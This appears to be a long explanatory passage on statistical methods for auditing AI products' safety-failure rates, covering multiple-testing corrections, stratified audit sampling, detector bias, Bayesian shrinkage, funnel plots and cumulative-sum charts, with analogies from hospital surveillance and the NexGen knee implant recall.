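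Something similar happened with clot-dissolving drugs for heart attacks. Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, report that 24 trials combined showed a 22% reduction in deaths, but only five were statistically significant on their own. As a result, doctors were slow to recognise the value of streptokinase, the main drug in those trials. The 22% figure combines the comparisons within each trial instead of adding up all the deaths, so it avoids some of the problems of a pooled failure rate.

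Separate tests do better when the risk is concentrated. Suppose one of the twelve products fails at 10 per 10,000 and the other eleven at 0.1. The company's pooled rate is 0.93, so it meets the threshold, and the pooled test raises an alarm only 3% of the time. A separate test detects the bad product 88% of the time. A regulator who doesn't know which pattern to expect can run both kinds of test, but the pooled test adds a thirteenth chance of a false alarm.

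### Correcting for many tests

If fifty products are exactly at the threshold and each independent test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%. FDA's *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022) makes the same calculation for drug trials that measure several outcomes. With ten independent outcomes, each with a 2.5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is about 22%.

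By this formula, twelve tests at 5% would give a 46% chance of at least one false alarm. The twelve small products had only a 16% chance because failures come in whole numbers. Raising the alarm at two failures would push the false alarm rate per test above the permitted 5%, while waiting for three lowers it to 1.4%. Waiting for three also misses more products that exceed the threshold.

Testing only the product that looks worst still carries the false-alarm risk of testing them all, because the evaluator has to look at every product to find it. For the same reason, the FDA asks drug companies to specify their outcomes and analyses in advance.

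The *Bonferroni correction* divides the permitted risk of a false alarm by the number of tests. With twelve products, each test is allowed a risk of 5%/12, or 0.42%. For the products with 5,000 conversations, this raises the number of failures needed for an alarm from three to four. The chance of any false alarm falls from 16% to 2%, but when all the products are at twice the threshold, the chance of at least one alarm also falls, from 63% to 21%. The chance of an alarm for a given product at that level falls from 8% to 2%.

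Tests of larger products also lose power. With 100,000 conversations, a product that fails at twice the threshold rate has an 84% chance of reaching the 16 failures needed to show a violation. If it is one of fifty products, the correction raises the requirement to 22 failures, and the chance falls to 36%. The companion app, with 200 failures, would still fail the test, so the correction matters most for products moderately over the threshold.

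EPA aims to keep the chance of any false alarm at a site to 10% a year. Testing about 40 substances at 20 wells twice a year means 1,600 tests, so each can have a false-alarm risk of only 0.00625%. Testing ten substances instead would allow four times that risk per test. EPA advises sites to limit formal testing to perhaps 10 to 15 reliable indicators, partly because chemicals from the same leak tend to appear together. It also recommends judging a monitoring programme by its power, or chance of detecting pollution, when only one substance in one well is affected, and advises against averaging the power of strong and weak tests. An AI regulator that followed this advice would report the power for a developer's smallest product separately.

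A less strict approach controls the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of alarms that are false. The evaluator calculates a *p*-value for each product, which is the probability of at least as many failures as were observed if the product were exactly at the threshold. The usual procedure, Benjamini-Hochberg, ranks the *p*-values from smallest to largest. With *m* products and a permitted rate of 5%, it finds the largest *k* for which the *k*th *p*-value is at most *k* × 5%/*m*, and flags the first *k* products.

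Suppose four of the twelve small products have three failures each and the others have none. The *p*-value for three failures is 1.4%, which is above the Bonferroni limit of 0.42%, so that correction flags none of them. The other procedure sets the limit for the fourth-ranked product at 4 × 0.42%, or 1.7%, so it flags all four. The second procedure suits a regulator choosing which products to investigate, because a false alarm then leads only to an unnecessary inspection. If an alarm leads directly to withdrawal, the stricter Bonferroni correction is easier to defend.

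### When every product has to pass

A developer that has to prove every product meets the threshold doesn't need to correct for multiple testing. In an *intersection-union test*, each product is tested at the 5% level, and the company passes only if all of them pass. Berger (1980), in *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling*, analysed this rule for goods that have to meet several standards, such as upholstery fabric with limits on strength, colourfastness and flammability.

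Suppose at least one product exceeds the threshold. The company can pass only if that product passes its own test, which happens at most 5% of the time. Requiring the other products to pass too can only lower that chance, so the risk of wrongly passing the company is at most 5%, however many products it has and whether or not their results are independent. Berger points out that this risk is highest when one product barely exceeds the threshold and all the others are well below it.

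But the rule also fails many safe companies. If twenty safe products each have a 90% chance of passing, and their results are independent, all twenty pass only 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). FDA gives an example in which a drug has to succeed on two independent outcomes. A trial with 80% power for each outcome has only 64% power for both. FDA recommends a larger trial in such cases and rejects loosening the 5% level to make up for the lost power.

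For all twenty products to pass 90% of the time, each needs a 99.5% chance of passing. If their true failure rates are half the threshold, this takes about 500,000 conversations per product, compared with 255,000 for a 90% chance. Some products could never produce that much data. The company with twelve products of 5,000 conversations each would fail even with no failures in any of them.

A better statistical test might fail fewer acceptable products, but probably not many fewer. Berger shows that, under certain conditions, no other rule in a broad class passes acceptable products more often. Liu and Berger (1993), in *Uniformly More Powerful, One-Sided Tests for Hypotheses About Linear Inequalities*, found an intersection-union test with more power than the standard likelihood ratio test, but their result applies to normally distributed measurements, not counts of rare failures.

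### Testing whether products differ

A developer might propose to test first whether its products have different failure rates, and pool them if the test finds no difference. The usual method is a chi-squared test, which compares the observed failures *O*ₖ in each product with the number *E*ₖ expected if all products had the pooled rate:

χ² = Σ (*O*ₖ − *E*ₖ)² / *E*ₖ

In the three-product example, the expected numbers are about 601 for the assistant, 60 for the coding tool and 6.7 for the companion app. The observed numbers are 450, 18 and 200. This gives a χ² of about 5,660, almost all of it from the companion app. With three products, anything above 6.0 is significant at the 5% level.

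With little data, the test can miss differences that matter. Suppose twelve products have 5,000 conversations each, and one has four failures, six have one each and five have none. The χ² is 16.4, below the 19.7 needed for significance with twelve products, though the test is only approximate with so few failures. If the regulator pooled the products because of this result, it would count ten failures, one short of the eleven needed for an alarm. Tested separately, the product with four failures exceeds the threshold even after the Bonferroni correction.

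Failing to find a difference does not prove that there is none. Altman and Bland describe a trial of two treatments for bleeding veins that included only 100 patients, although a calculation had suggested it needed 1,800. The trial had a 5% chance of detecting the difference the researchers considered worthwhile. The researchers concluded that the treatments were equally effective, but the 95% confidence interval included differences in cure rates of up to 20 percentage points.

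Senn (1993) discusses a related problem in trials designed to show that two treatments are equivalent. Unlike a trial that finds a difference, a trial that finds none may have been unable to detect one. To justify pooling, a developer would instead have to show that its products' rates differ by less than a margin chosen in advance. Small products seldom have enough data to show this.

A significant difference doesn't always rule out pooling either. The assistant and the coding tool have clearly different rates, 0.5 and 0.2 per 10,000, but both are well below the threshold, so pooling them would hide no violation.

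## How should an audit sample be divided, and can small products borrow data from large ones?

The failure counts so far came from complete records. But a failure often goes unnoticed until someone reads the conversation, and nobody can read 10,000,000 conversations a month. Suppose an auditor of the three-product example can review 10,000 of them and recognises every failure in that sample. Whether the audit finds the problem in the companion app depends largely on how the auditor divides the 10,000 among the products.

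### Three ways to divide the sample

In *stratified sampling*, the auditor draws a separate random sample from each stratum, in this case each product. The simplest division is *proportional allocation*, which gives each product the same share of the sample as it has of the traffic. If *n* is the total sample and *n*ₖ is the number of conversations from product *k*, then

*n*ₖ = *n* × *N*ₖ / *N*

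The companion app has 1% of the traffic, so it gets 100 conversations. It fails in 0.2% of its conversations, so the auditor has a 0.998¹⁰⁰, or 82%, chance of seeing no failure.

*Neyman allocation*, which the statistician Jerzy Neyman published in 1934, also considers how much the outcomes vary within each product:

*n*ₖ = *n* × *N*ₖ*S*ₖ / Σ *N*ⱼ*S*ⱼ

Here *S*ₖ is the standard deviation within product *k*. *TS-Neyman* (2026) explains that this division minimises the variance of the overall estimate for a fixed sample size. For an event that either happens or doesn't, *S*ₖ is √(*r*ₖ(1 − *r*ₖ)). *AB/BA analysis* (2022) used this form to evaluate software that listens for a spoken keyword. It divided recordings into two strata by whether two models agreed on them, and estimated that the allocation would reduce annotation work by about 24% without loss of precision.

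The companion app's standard deviation is about six times the assistant's, but the assistant has ninety times the traffic, so Neyman allocation gives the app only about 620 conversations. A sample of that size has a 29% chance of containing no failures. *Equal allocation* gives each product a third of the sample, about 3,333 conversations, which lowers that chance to about 0.1% for the app.

The table compares these with a mixed design, which reserves 3,000 conversations for the app and divides the rest by Neyman's formula. The last column is the standard error of the pooled rate (the typical size of the error due to chance), calculated as the square root of Σ *w*ₖ² *r*ₖ(1 − *r*ₖ)/*n*ₖ.

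| Allocation | Assistant | Coding tool | Companion app | Chance of no failure in the app | Standard error of the pooled rate, per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 9,000 | 900 | 100 | 82% | 0.82 |
| Neyman | 8,820 | 560 | 620 | 29% | 0.72 |
| Equal | 3,333 | 3,333 | 3,333 | 0.1% | 1.11 |
| Mixed | 6,580 | 420 | 3,000 | 0.2% | 0.81 |

Estimating the pooled rate and finding a bad product call for different designs. Neyman allocation gives the pooled rate the smallest standard error, but it misses the app's failures in nearly three audits out of ten. The app has a weight of only 1% in the pooled rate, so even a large error in its own rate hardly affects the total, and Neyman allocation assigns most of the sample to other products. Finding one failure may also not be enough to show that the app exceeds the threshold. The chance of proving this at the 5% level is 18% with proportional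 allocation, 35% with Neyman allocation and 99% with equal allocation.

The conflict is milder than these figures suggest, because the mixed design almost always finds failures in the app and its pooled estimate has a standard error no larger than under proportional allocation. An auditor who would have accepted a proportional sample can therefore examine the small product thoroughly without making the pooled estimate less precise.

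None of the four designs measures the pooled rate of 0.67 well, because every standard error in the table is larger than that rate. A sample of 10,000 conversations can detect a product that fails at twenty times the threshold, but it can't show that the company complies. Neyman allocation would need about 520,000 conversations to reduce the standard error to 0.1.

### Allocating without knowing the rates

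Neyman's formula requires knowing the failure rates that the audit is supposed to measure. If the auditor assumes all three products fail equally often, the formula reduces to proportional allocation and the companion app gets 100 conversations again.

Dividing an audit sample according to poorly guessed variances can produce larger errors than dividing it proportionally. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) allocated human labels using variances guessed from automatic scores, without a pilot sample. Compared with proportional quotas, this lowered the mean squared error for 13 of 19 systems in one set of tests, but the effects ranged from a 49.5% reduction to a 71.7% increase. The method helped where the automatic scores reflected how much the human labels varied.

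The typical gain from a good guess may also be modest. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) sorted test questions into five strata by a second model's uncertainty. Equal and proportional allocation both gave a mean squared error of about 91% of that from simple random sampling, while allocation by estimated variance lowered it to 83.7% on average.

Another option is to sample in rounds and update the allocation after each one. A simple version of this can work badly when failures are rare. A first round of 100 companion conversations will probably contain no failures, so the estimated standard deviation will be zero and the formula will allocate nothing to the app in the next round. *TS-Neyman* instead uses Thompson sampling, which draws a plausible value from the remaining uncertainty, so a stratum without observed failures can still receive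 more of the sample. A guaranteed minimum for every product is a simpler protection and works even if nobody suspects the companion app in advance.

### Recovering the pooled rate with weights

An equal sample can't simply be averaged. It would contain about 7 failures in 10,000 conversations, nearly all from the companion app, although the company's true rate is 0.67. The auditor corrects for this by letting each reviewed conversation stand for *N*ₖ/*n*ₖ conversations of the same product. With equal allocation, that is 2,700 for the assistant, 270 for the coding tool and 30 for the companion app. If *f*ₖ is the number of failures found in product *k*, the estimated pooled rate is

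*R* = (1/*N*) Σ (*N*ₖ/*n*ₖ) *f*ₖ

This is the Horvitz-Thompson estimator, which weights each observation by the inverse of its chance of selection. It is unbiased, meaning it is right on average over repeated audits. The assistant's sample would contain 0.167 failures on average, and multiplying that by 2,700 gives 450, the assistant's true number of failures. The same calculation gives 18 for the coding tool and 200 for the companion app.

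A single audit's pooled estimate can still be far off. If the auditor finds seven failures in the app and none elsewhere, the estimate is 7 × 30 = 210 failures, or 0.21 per 10,000 conversations. One failure found in the assistant would add 2,700 to the total and raise the estimate to 2.9 per 10,000. The audit still gives a useful direct estimate for the app, seven failures in 3,333 conversations, or 21 per 10,000. One sample can therefore measure both the pooled rate and each product's rate if the auditor keeps the weights for the pooled rate, reports the products separately, and reviews enough conversations for each.

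### A clinical audit that sampled by suspected risk

Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used this approach to audit medical AI in *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*. They ran seven systems through 300 patient cases from three sources, although not every system received every case. At each stage of a case, the system decided on tests and treatment using only the evidence available by then. This produced 1,289 *trajectories*, each of which is one system's run through one case. A language model, the judge, rated every decision for potential harm and for whether it was clinically acceptable.

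Physicians couldn't check every decision, so the researchers used the judge's ratings to choose a sample of 300 trajectories. Within each source, they divided the trajectories into up to eight strata by whether the final diagnosis was acceptable, whether any earlier decision was clinically unacceptable, and whether any was potentially unsafe. They sampled at least two trajectories from every stratum that had that many. They allocated the rest of the sample in proportion to stratum size, giving double weight to strata with unacceptable or potentially unsafe decisions. Three annotators with clinical backgrounds rated each decision, and a senior physician settled wide disagreements.

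Each sampled trajectory then represented *N*ₕ/*n*ₕ trajectories in its stratum *h*. In the hospital cohort of 96 heart patients from one Chinese hospital, a weighted estimate of 55.2% of the trajectories with an acceptable final diagnosis included a potentially unsafe decision. The 95% interval was wide, from 42.9% to 66.9%, even though the audit had thousands of human ratings.

The sample wasn't stratified by system, so there was limited direct evidence about each one. Chen and colleagues therefore used *post-stratification*, which applies the physicians' average result in each stratum to every system. If system *s* has *N*ₛₕ trajectories in stratum *h*, and *y*ₕ is the physicians' rate there, the system's estimated rate is

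*R*ₛ = Σ *N*ₛₕ *y*ₕ / Σ *N*ₛₕ

To estimate the share of acceptable diagnoses that were reached by an unsafe route, they divided one corrected estimate by another. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, this share was 43.3% based on the judge's ratings and 35.2% after the correction.

Post-stratification works only if the physicians' results within a stratum don't depend on the system. Suppose they would confirm 80% of the judge's warnings about one system and 20% about another. Post-stratification would apply the same average to both and make the first look safer than it is. Chen and colleagues tested this assumption by comparing three groups of systems within each stratum that had at least six sampled trajectories. They decided to report rates per system only if no stratum showed a significant difference, and to give the direct estimates alongside those rates.

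That check is sensible but weak. A test with so few trajectories can easily miss a real difference, and comparing groups can't reveal differences between systems in the same group. A developer applying the method to its products would face the same problem. The companion app could borrow human reviews from the assistant, but only if the developer assumes that the judge is equally reliable for both.

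### When a detector misses more failures in one product

An automated detector can screen all 10,000,000 conversations, but its error rates may differ between products. For example, it might detect a failed coding request more easily than encouragement of self-harm in a long, affectionate conversation. Suppose the detector finds 90% of failures in the assistant and the coding tool but only 30% in the companion app, with no false alarms.

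| Product | True failures | Detected failures | After correction with one average detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 450 | 405 | 562 |
| Coding tool | 18 | 16 | 22 |
| Companion app | 200 | 60 | 83 |
| All three together | 668 | 481 | 668 |

The detector finds only 6 of the app's 20 failures per 10,000, so the app looks more than three times as safe as it is. If the auditor knows that the detector finds 72% of all failures and divides every count by 0.72, the total will be right, but the app's rate will be too low, at 8.3 per 10,000, and the assistant's will be too high. The app still fails in this example, but one with a true rate of 3 per 10,000 would have a detected rate of 0.9 and pass.

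Correcting each product's failure estimate requires that product's own detection rate, which an auditor can learn only from human review. Checking flagged conversations removes false alarms but doesn't find missed failures. In this example, the app's unflagged conversations still contain 140 failures, or about 14 per 10,000. By the rule of three, the auditor would need to review about 2,100 unflagged conversations for a 95% chance of finding even one failure. Estimating the detection rate accurately would take many more.

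In the clinical audit the judge mostly erred in the other direction, rating 50.0% of decisions potentially unsafe, compared with 23.5% for the physicians. Its error may also have varied between sources. For the three open-weight models that ran on every source, the judge's ratings imply that about 93% of acceptable diagnoses were reached by unsafe routes in both the Chinese hospital and a set of US hospital records. The physicians' estimates were 63.6% for the Chinese hospital and 76.2% for the US records. The interval for the US figure, 59.5% to 87.5%, includes the Chinese figure, so the difference between sources could be due to chance.

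Human labels are also imperfect. In a pilot study for the same audit, ten annotators rated the same 50 decisions for moderate or severe potential harm. Their agreement was 0.16, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If reviewers of the companion app apply a stricter standard than reviewers of the assistant, the products' rates can differ for that reason alone.

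Knowing where a detector is unreliable also helps an auditor decide how to divide the sample. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) calculated how many human reviews an evaluator needs when a language model has already scored everything. Stratification reduced the number of reviews needed by up to 12.9% when the model predicted human ratings well in one stratum and poorly in the other. Human reviews are more useful in the stratum with poor predictions, because they add little information where the model already predicts the ratings well.

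### Partial pooling

Some products have had too few conversations for an auditor to draw a larger sample. Suppose a new product has had only 5,000 conversations, with 5 failures, so its observed rate is 10 per 10,000. The auditor could judge it on these data alone or ignore them and use the company's pooled rate. *Partial pooling* is a compromise that sets the estimate between the product's own rate and a typical rate for similar products.

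A common way to do this for rare events is the gamma-Poisson model. Let λ be the product's true failures per 10,000 conversations and *E* its exposure in units of 10,000, here 0.5. The number of failures *y* follows a Poisson distribution with mean λ*E*. Before seeing the data, the auditor describes the plausible values of λ with a gamma distribution, the *prior*, with shape *a* and mean *a*/*b*. After *y* failures, the estimate is

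(*a* + *y*) / (*b* + *E*)

The prior therefore counts as much as *b* × 10,000 earlier conversations with *a* failures. If its mean is 0.5 failures per 10,000 conversations, a shape of *a* = 1 gives *b* = 2, which is equivalent to 20,000 conversations with 1 failure. A shape of 10 gives *b* = 20, which is equivalent to 200,000 conversations with 10 failures.

| Prior | Calculation | Estimate per 10,000 | Result | Probability that the true rate exceeds 1 per 10,000 |
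|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, shape 1 | (1 + 5) / (2 + 0.5) | 2.4 | fails | 96% |
| Strong, shape 10 | (10 + 5) / (20 + 0.5) | 0.73 | passes | 9% |

A direct test would clearly find a violation from five failures in 5,000 conversations, because a product exactly at the threshold would have five or more only about 0.02% of the time. With the strong prior, the same five failures lead to the opposite result. The prior outweighs them because it gives a new product only a 0.5% chance of exceeding the threshold before any of its own data are counted.

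The effect fades as data accumulate. If the product kept failing at 10 per 10,000, even the estimate from the strong prior would exceed the threshold after about 11,000 conversations. By then there would have been about 11 failures instead of 5.

This pull towards the typical rate, which statisticians call *shrinkage*, reduces false alarms. A product whose true rate is 0.5 per 10,000 has a 22% chance of at least one failure in 5,000 conversations. A single failure gives it an observed rate of 2 per 10,000, which exceeds the threshold, while the estimates from the weak prior (0.8) and the strong prior (0.54) stay below it.

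English hospital targets show the risk of relying on one small count. The government wanted to halve bloodstream infections with MRSA, a bacterium that resists common antibiotics, and set each NHS trust (an organisation that runs one or more hospitals) a target based on its count in 2003–04. *Statistical methods for healthcare regulation* (Spiegelhalter, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues, 2012) describes a trust in Somerset that had 23 cases in that baseline year, down from 37 the year before. Over the next four years it had 40, 41, 38 and 17 cases, and it missed its target in three of them. The paper recommends using several years of data for baselines, or shrinkage where only one year is available.

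### Who should set the prior

The prior can determine the result, so a developer that chooses the prior after seeing the data can choose whether to pass. Estimating the prior from other products' records, a method known as *empirical Bayes*, still requires someone to decide which products to include, even though it seems more objective.

Suppose the auditor chooses the gamma prior that matches the mean and spread of the observed rates in the three-product example. With all three products, the mean is 6.9 per 10,000 and the spread is so large that the prior is very weak (shape 0.37). The new product's estimated rate is then 9.7 per 10,000, and the product fails. If the developer includes only the assistant and the coding tool, the mean is 0.35 and the shape is 2.7, so the estimate falls to 0.93 and the product passes. Two or three products are far too few to estimate a spread reliably, but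 the example shows how omitting the companion app could let another dangerous product pass.

A regulator has good reason to set the prior itself, including the list of comparison products, before the new product launches. The developer may know more about the product and could propose a prior, but should have to justify it with data from similar uses. Publishing the observed rate and the results under both a weak and a strong prior would let others see how much the results depend on the prior. If the two priors lead to different results, as they do here, the regulator could ask for more data instead of declaring a pass.

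The FDA uses a gamma-Poisson method to look for drug side effects in reports of suspected harm. The method shrinks scores towards the value expected if drug and event are unrelated, especially when there are few reports. It goes back to *Bayesian data mining in large frequency tables* (1999), which searched for unusually large counts in tables with millions of drug-event combinations, most of which had one report or none. Strong shrinkage is easier to defend when ranking signals for further attention, as this method does, than when applying a safety threshold, where it could clear a product.

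### Protecting outliers

With a gamma prior, the prior's relative weight in the estimate is *b*/(*b* + *E*), which depends on the exposure *E* but not on the number of failures. A product with a very bad record is therefore pulled towards the average by the same fraction as an ordinary product with the same exposure. A *heavy-tailed* prior gives more probability to extreme rates, so the pull weakens when a product's data are far from those of typical products.

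One simple way to thicken the tail is to combine two gamma distributions. Suppose the auditor gives the strong prior a weight of 99% and gives the other 1% to a broad distribution with shape 1 and a mean of 10 per 10,000. The estimate for the product with five failures rises from 0.73 to 9.8 per 10,000, because five failures are thousands of times more likely under the broad distribution than under the strong prior. The estimate for a product with one failure in 5,000 conversations barely changes, from 0.54 to 0.56. The 1% weight is enough to reverse the result for the outlier without causing a false alarm for the ordinary product.

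Datta and Dunson (2016) developed more flexible priors for data in which most counts are close to zero. They argue that common models, which set some rates to exactly zero and draw the others from a simple distribution such as the gamma, are too restrictive to perform well. A mixture may still suit a safety rule better than a more elaborate prior, because a regulator can state the allowance for dangerous products as a single number.

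### Comparing many products with funnel plots

Hospital regulators have long had to compare large and small units. A *funnel plot* shows each unit as a point, with its rate on the vertical axis and the precision of that rate, which increases with the unit's size, on the horizontal axis. A horizontal line marks the standard. Curved *control limits* above and below it show how far a unit's rate could differ from the standard by chance. The limits are far apart for small units and close together for large ones, which gives the plot its funnel shape.

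For a threshold of *T* per 10,000 conversations and an exposure of *E* × 10,000 conversations, the upper limit at three standard deviations is approximately *T* + 3√(*T*/*E*). With *T* = 1, the limit is 1.1 for the assistant, 1.3 for the coding tool and 1.9 for the companion app, whose rate of 20 is far above it. A product with 5,000 conversations has a limit of about 5.2, although counts this small need an exact calculation.

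Spiegelhalter and colleagues plotted the change in MRSA rates at 168 trusts between 2006–07 and 2007–08. Sixteen trusts were outside the 95% limits, compared with 8.4 expected by chance, so perhaps half were false alarms. Three were outside the stricter 99.8% limits, compared with fewer than one expected by chance. *Detecting Hospital Outliers in Post-Pancreatectomy Care Using Funnel Plots* compared deaths after pancreas surgery at 176 hospitals, and the stricter limits were again more informative. In 2009–2014, ten hospitals were outside the 95% limits, about as many as chance would produce, but seven were outside the 99.8% limits.

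The standard at the centre of the plot matters as much as the limits. *Benchmarking survival outcomes* notes that this standard can be an external target or an overall average. A plot centred on the average identifies products that are worse than the others, but if every product has a failure rate five times the threshold, none stands out. An auditor enforcing a threshold should therefore centre the plot on that threshold.

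Funnel plots also work better with complete records than with samples. *Benchmarked performance charts using principal components analysis*, a study of HIV care, describes them as unsuitable for audits based on random samples because they need data on all patients to be unbiased. An auditor who used one for sampled AI conversations would at least have to calculate the limits from the number of conversations reviewed, not the product's total traffic.

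### Watching for change with cumulative-sum charts

A funnel plot covers a fixed period, so a product that becomes dangerous late in the period may not stand out. A *cumulative-sum chart* updates a running score *C* after every case and raises an alarm when the score crosses a set level:

*C*ₜ = max(0, *C*ₜ₋₁ + *W*ₜ)

The term *W*ₜ is the logarithm of how much more likely the latest outcome is at an unacceptable failure rate than at an acceptable one. If those rates are 2 and 1 per 10,000, each failure adds 0.69 and each conversation without a failure subtracts about 0.0001. At the threshold, 10,000 conversations add 0.69 and subtract 1 on average, so the score tends to fall back to zero. At the companion app's rate of 20 failures per 10,000, the same number of conversations would add about 14 and subtract 1. With an illustrative alarm level of 5, the app would trigger the alarm after about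 3,900 conversations, or little more than a day.

Imperial College London has used such charts, adjusted for each patient's risk, to monitor deaths at English hospital trusts since 2007. *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system* (Cecil, Bottle and colleagues, 2018) reports that the system covers 122 groups of diagnoses and procedures at 135 trusts, or about 16,500 separate series. The alarm level gives each series a 0.1% chance of a false alarm per year, which still means up to 17 false alarms a year across all the series. A 5% chance would have meant more than 800. Of the 255 alerts in almost three years, up to 49 could have been due to chance.

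An early alert from the mortality surveillance system was critical in triggering the investigation of Stafford Hospital, which found severe failings in emergency care. *National hospital mortality surveillance system* (Cecil, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2018) examined 204 alerts from 2011 to 2013. The regulator pursued 154 of them, and the trusts' own reviews found care that could be improved in 106 of those (69%). In 38 (25%), the trusts thought the failings might have affected patients' outcomes. The study didn't compare services that had alerts with services that had none, so it doesn't show how many of the problems would have turned up in any review.

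The effect of the alerts on deaths is harder to establish. The first of these studies found that the risk of death fell by 61% in the nine months after an alert, but some of that fall would have happened anyway. An alert occurs when deaths are unusually high, and a rate that is high partly by chance tends to fall afterwards. The median delay between crossing the alarm level and the letter to the trust was 15 weeks, and much of the fall came before hospitals could have acted on the letter.

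The hospital system also withheld alerts where fewer than five deaths were expected. A similar rule for AI would leave new and small products unmonitored at first. At a threshold of 1 failure per 10,000 conversations, a product would need 50,000 conversations to reach five expected failures. The companion app has that many in half a month, while a product with 5,000 conversations a month would need ten months.

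## What counts as one product, and what if the dangerous subset is not a product?

The tests and samples described so far assume a fixed list of products, but a product name is a commercial label that can cover versions with very different failure rates. The dangerous conversations may also be spread across products, for instance if a model behaves badly mainly in very long conversations. Testing each product separately can then hide the problem, just as pooling all of the company's deployments does. The same problem arose with knee replacements, when registries compared implants by brand while one combination of parts within a popular brand was coming loose.

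### How many knees one brand contains

A standard total knee replacement has up to four parts: a femoral component on the thigh bone, a tibial tray on the shin bone, a plastic insert between them, and a component for the kneecap, which some surgeons leave out. Manufacturers sell several versions of each part under one brand name.

*Implant brand portfolios, the potential for camouflage of data* (2021) counts the possible combinations for hypothetical brands. The simplest brand has two designs, one that keeps a ligament at the back of the knee (cruciate-retaining) and one that does the ligament's work itself (posterior-stabilised). Surgeons can fit each with or without a kneecap component, which makes four combinations. Offering two options for each component raises the number to 32. A modest brand with two femoral components in both designs, two inserts and a kneecap component, all in cemented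 and uncemented versions, reaches 192. If the brand also has two trays, for example, the total follows from

2 designs × 2 femoral components × 2 trays × 2 inserts × 4 ways to fix femur and tibia × 3 kneecap options = 192,

where the kneecap options are none, cemented and uncemented.

When a registry publishes one result for the whole brand, the good combinations can hide a bad one. The paper calls this masking within a brand *camouflage*. Publishing 192 separate results would not solve it, because 20,000 knees spread evenly over 192 combinations leave about 104 in each. If 2% of knees need another operation within five years, that is about two operations per combination, too few to distinguish a bad design from chance.

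### The NexGen knee

NexGen, made by the US company Zimmer Biomet, was the second most popular knee replacement brand in the UK, according to *High rate of tibial debonding and failure in a popular knee replacement*. The usual measure of failure is *revision*, a further operation on the replaced joint. In UK registry data, NexGen's revision rate after five years was 2.17%, combining both designs and several trays.

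Surgeons in Glasgow suspected that a newer, cheaper tray was coming loose more often than the one it replaced. In *Significant differences in rates of aseptic loosening between two variations*, Brown, Ramasubbu and colleagues (2021) compared the two trays in operations from 2009 to 2015. Aseptic loosening means the implant comes loose without an infection.

| Tibial tray | Knees | Revisions within five years | Revisions for aseptic loosening |
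|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 759 | 14 (1.84%) | 2 (0.26%) |
| Newer | 1,413 | 48 (3.40%) | 20 (1.42%) |
| Both | 2,172 | 62 (2.85%) | 22 (1.01%) |

The difference in loosening was statistically significant, although it rested on only two cases with the older tray. The difference in all revisions narrowly missed significance (*p* = 0.056). The cause is also uncertain, because the older tray had a factory coating that the newer one lacked, and the hospital changed its brand of bone cement during the study. But an evaluator deciding which knees to count separately can act on a difference in rates without knowing its cause.

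*High rate of tibial debonding and failure in a popular knee replacement* reports worse results from one surgeon, who fitted 352 NexGen knees with the newer tray between 2013 and 2016. Of these, 62 (17.6%) needed revision after at least five years. The surgeon's technique and patients also affect this rate, so it is weaker evidence about the implant than a national rate.

The UK's National Joint Registry, which records joint replacements in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, had heard of the problem years earlier. In 2014, a surgeon asked it to look into high-flexion NexGen knees, according to *Knee Replacements* (Smyth, 2025), a health minister's answer to Parliament. The data didn't meet the registry's threshold for an outlier, but the registry still told the UK's medical device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), because the knees seemed to fail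 in one particular way. The MHRA discussed this with the manufacturer and closed the matter. The registry reported the problem again in 2021, with more data and a stronger signal.

Zimmer Biomet recalled all unused trays of this type on 6 December 2022. On 15 February 2023, the MHRA advised hospitals to offer affected patients follow-up, according to NHS National Services Scotland's *MHRA Device Safety Information* (2023). More than 10,000 patients had received the tray in the preceding decade, according to the BBC's *Knee implant used by NHS known for years to be faulty*. Surgeons told the BBC that the company had been slow to acknowledge the problem. The company replied that it acts appropriately when new data become available.

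### What the finer analysis found

The registry singled out two combinations, the newer tray with either the LPS Flex or the LPS Flex GSF, which are both posterior-stabilised femoral components. For each combination, it divided the number of revisions by the number expected from the results of other knees, adjusting for the patients' sex and age group and the year of the operation. MHRA's *NexGen Knee replacement* (2023) gives the ratios relative to all other knees, and Zimmer's *Urgent Medical Device Field Safety Notice (Removal)* (2022) gives them relative to posterior-stabilised knees of other brands.

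| Femoral component with the newer tray | Knees | Compared with | Ratio for all revisions (95% interval) | Ratio for loosening (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LPS Flex | 6,859 | All other knees | 2.04 (1.83 to 2.26) | 5.41 (4.64 to 6.28) |
| LPS Flex | 6,859 | Other posterior-stabilised brands | 1.73 (1.55 to 1.92) | 3.49 (2.99 to 4.04) |
| LPS Flex GSF | 3,571 | All other knees | 1.85 (1.58 to 2.16) | 4.49 (3.55 to 5.62) |
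| LPS Flex GSF | 3,571 | Other posterior-stabilised brands | 1.56 (1.33 to 1.82) | 2.86 (2.26 to 3.58) |

The registry normally calls an implant an outlier only if the lower end of the interval is above 2. None of the ratios for revisions for any cause meets that standard, but every ratio for loosening does. The failures were concentrated in one cause as well as in particular combinations of parts, so counting all causes together hid part of the excess even after the registry had isolated the knees with those combinations.

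Neither part was bad by itself. Howard and Wilton, who both hold posts at the registry, write in *Which implants have been identified as ‘outliers’ by the NJR* that the same tray has good revision rates with many other femoral components. Measuring the tray across all its uses would therefore have diluted the problem. The recall still removed the tray from every use and left the two femoral components on the market. Follow-up covered only patients with a failing combination. Smyth counts 9,125 such cases in 102 hospitals, out of 11,965 implanted, after excluding patients who had died or already had a revision.

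Smyth also reports that 7% of these combinations fail within ten years. That is below the 10% benchmark used at the time, so the combination would have passed even if it had been tested separately. Comparison with other knees exposed the problem. The benchmark has since fallen to 5%, which the combination would fail.

### How the registry looks for outliers now

Under its standard test, the National Joint Registry (2024) reports an implant to the MHRA if the implant's revision rate is more than twice that of its group, allowing for confidence intervals. The rate is the number of revisions per 100 *prosthesis-years*, where one prosthesis-year is one implant in place for one year. In data up to December 2023, 18 knee brands were on the list.

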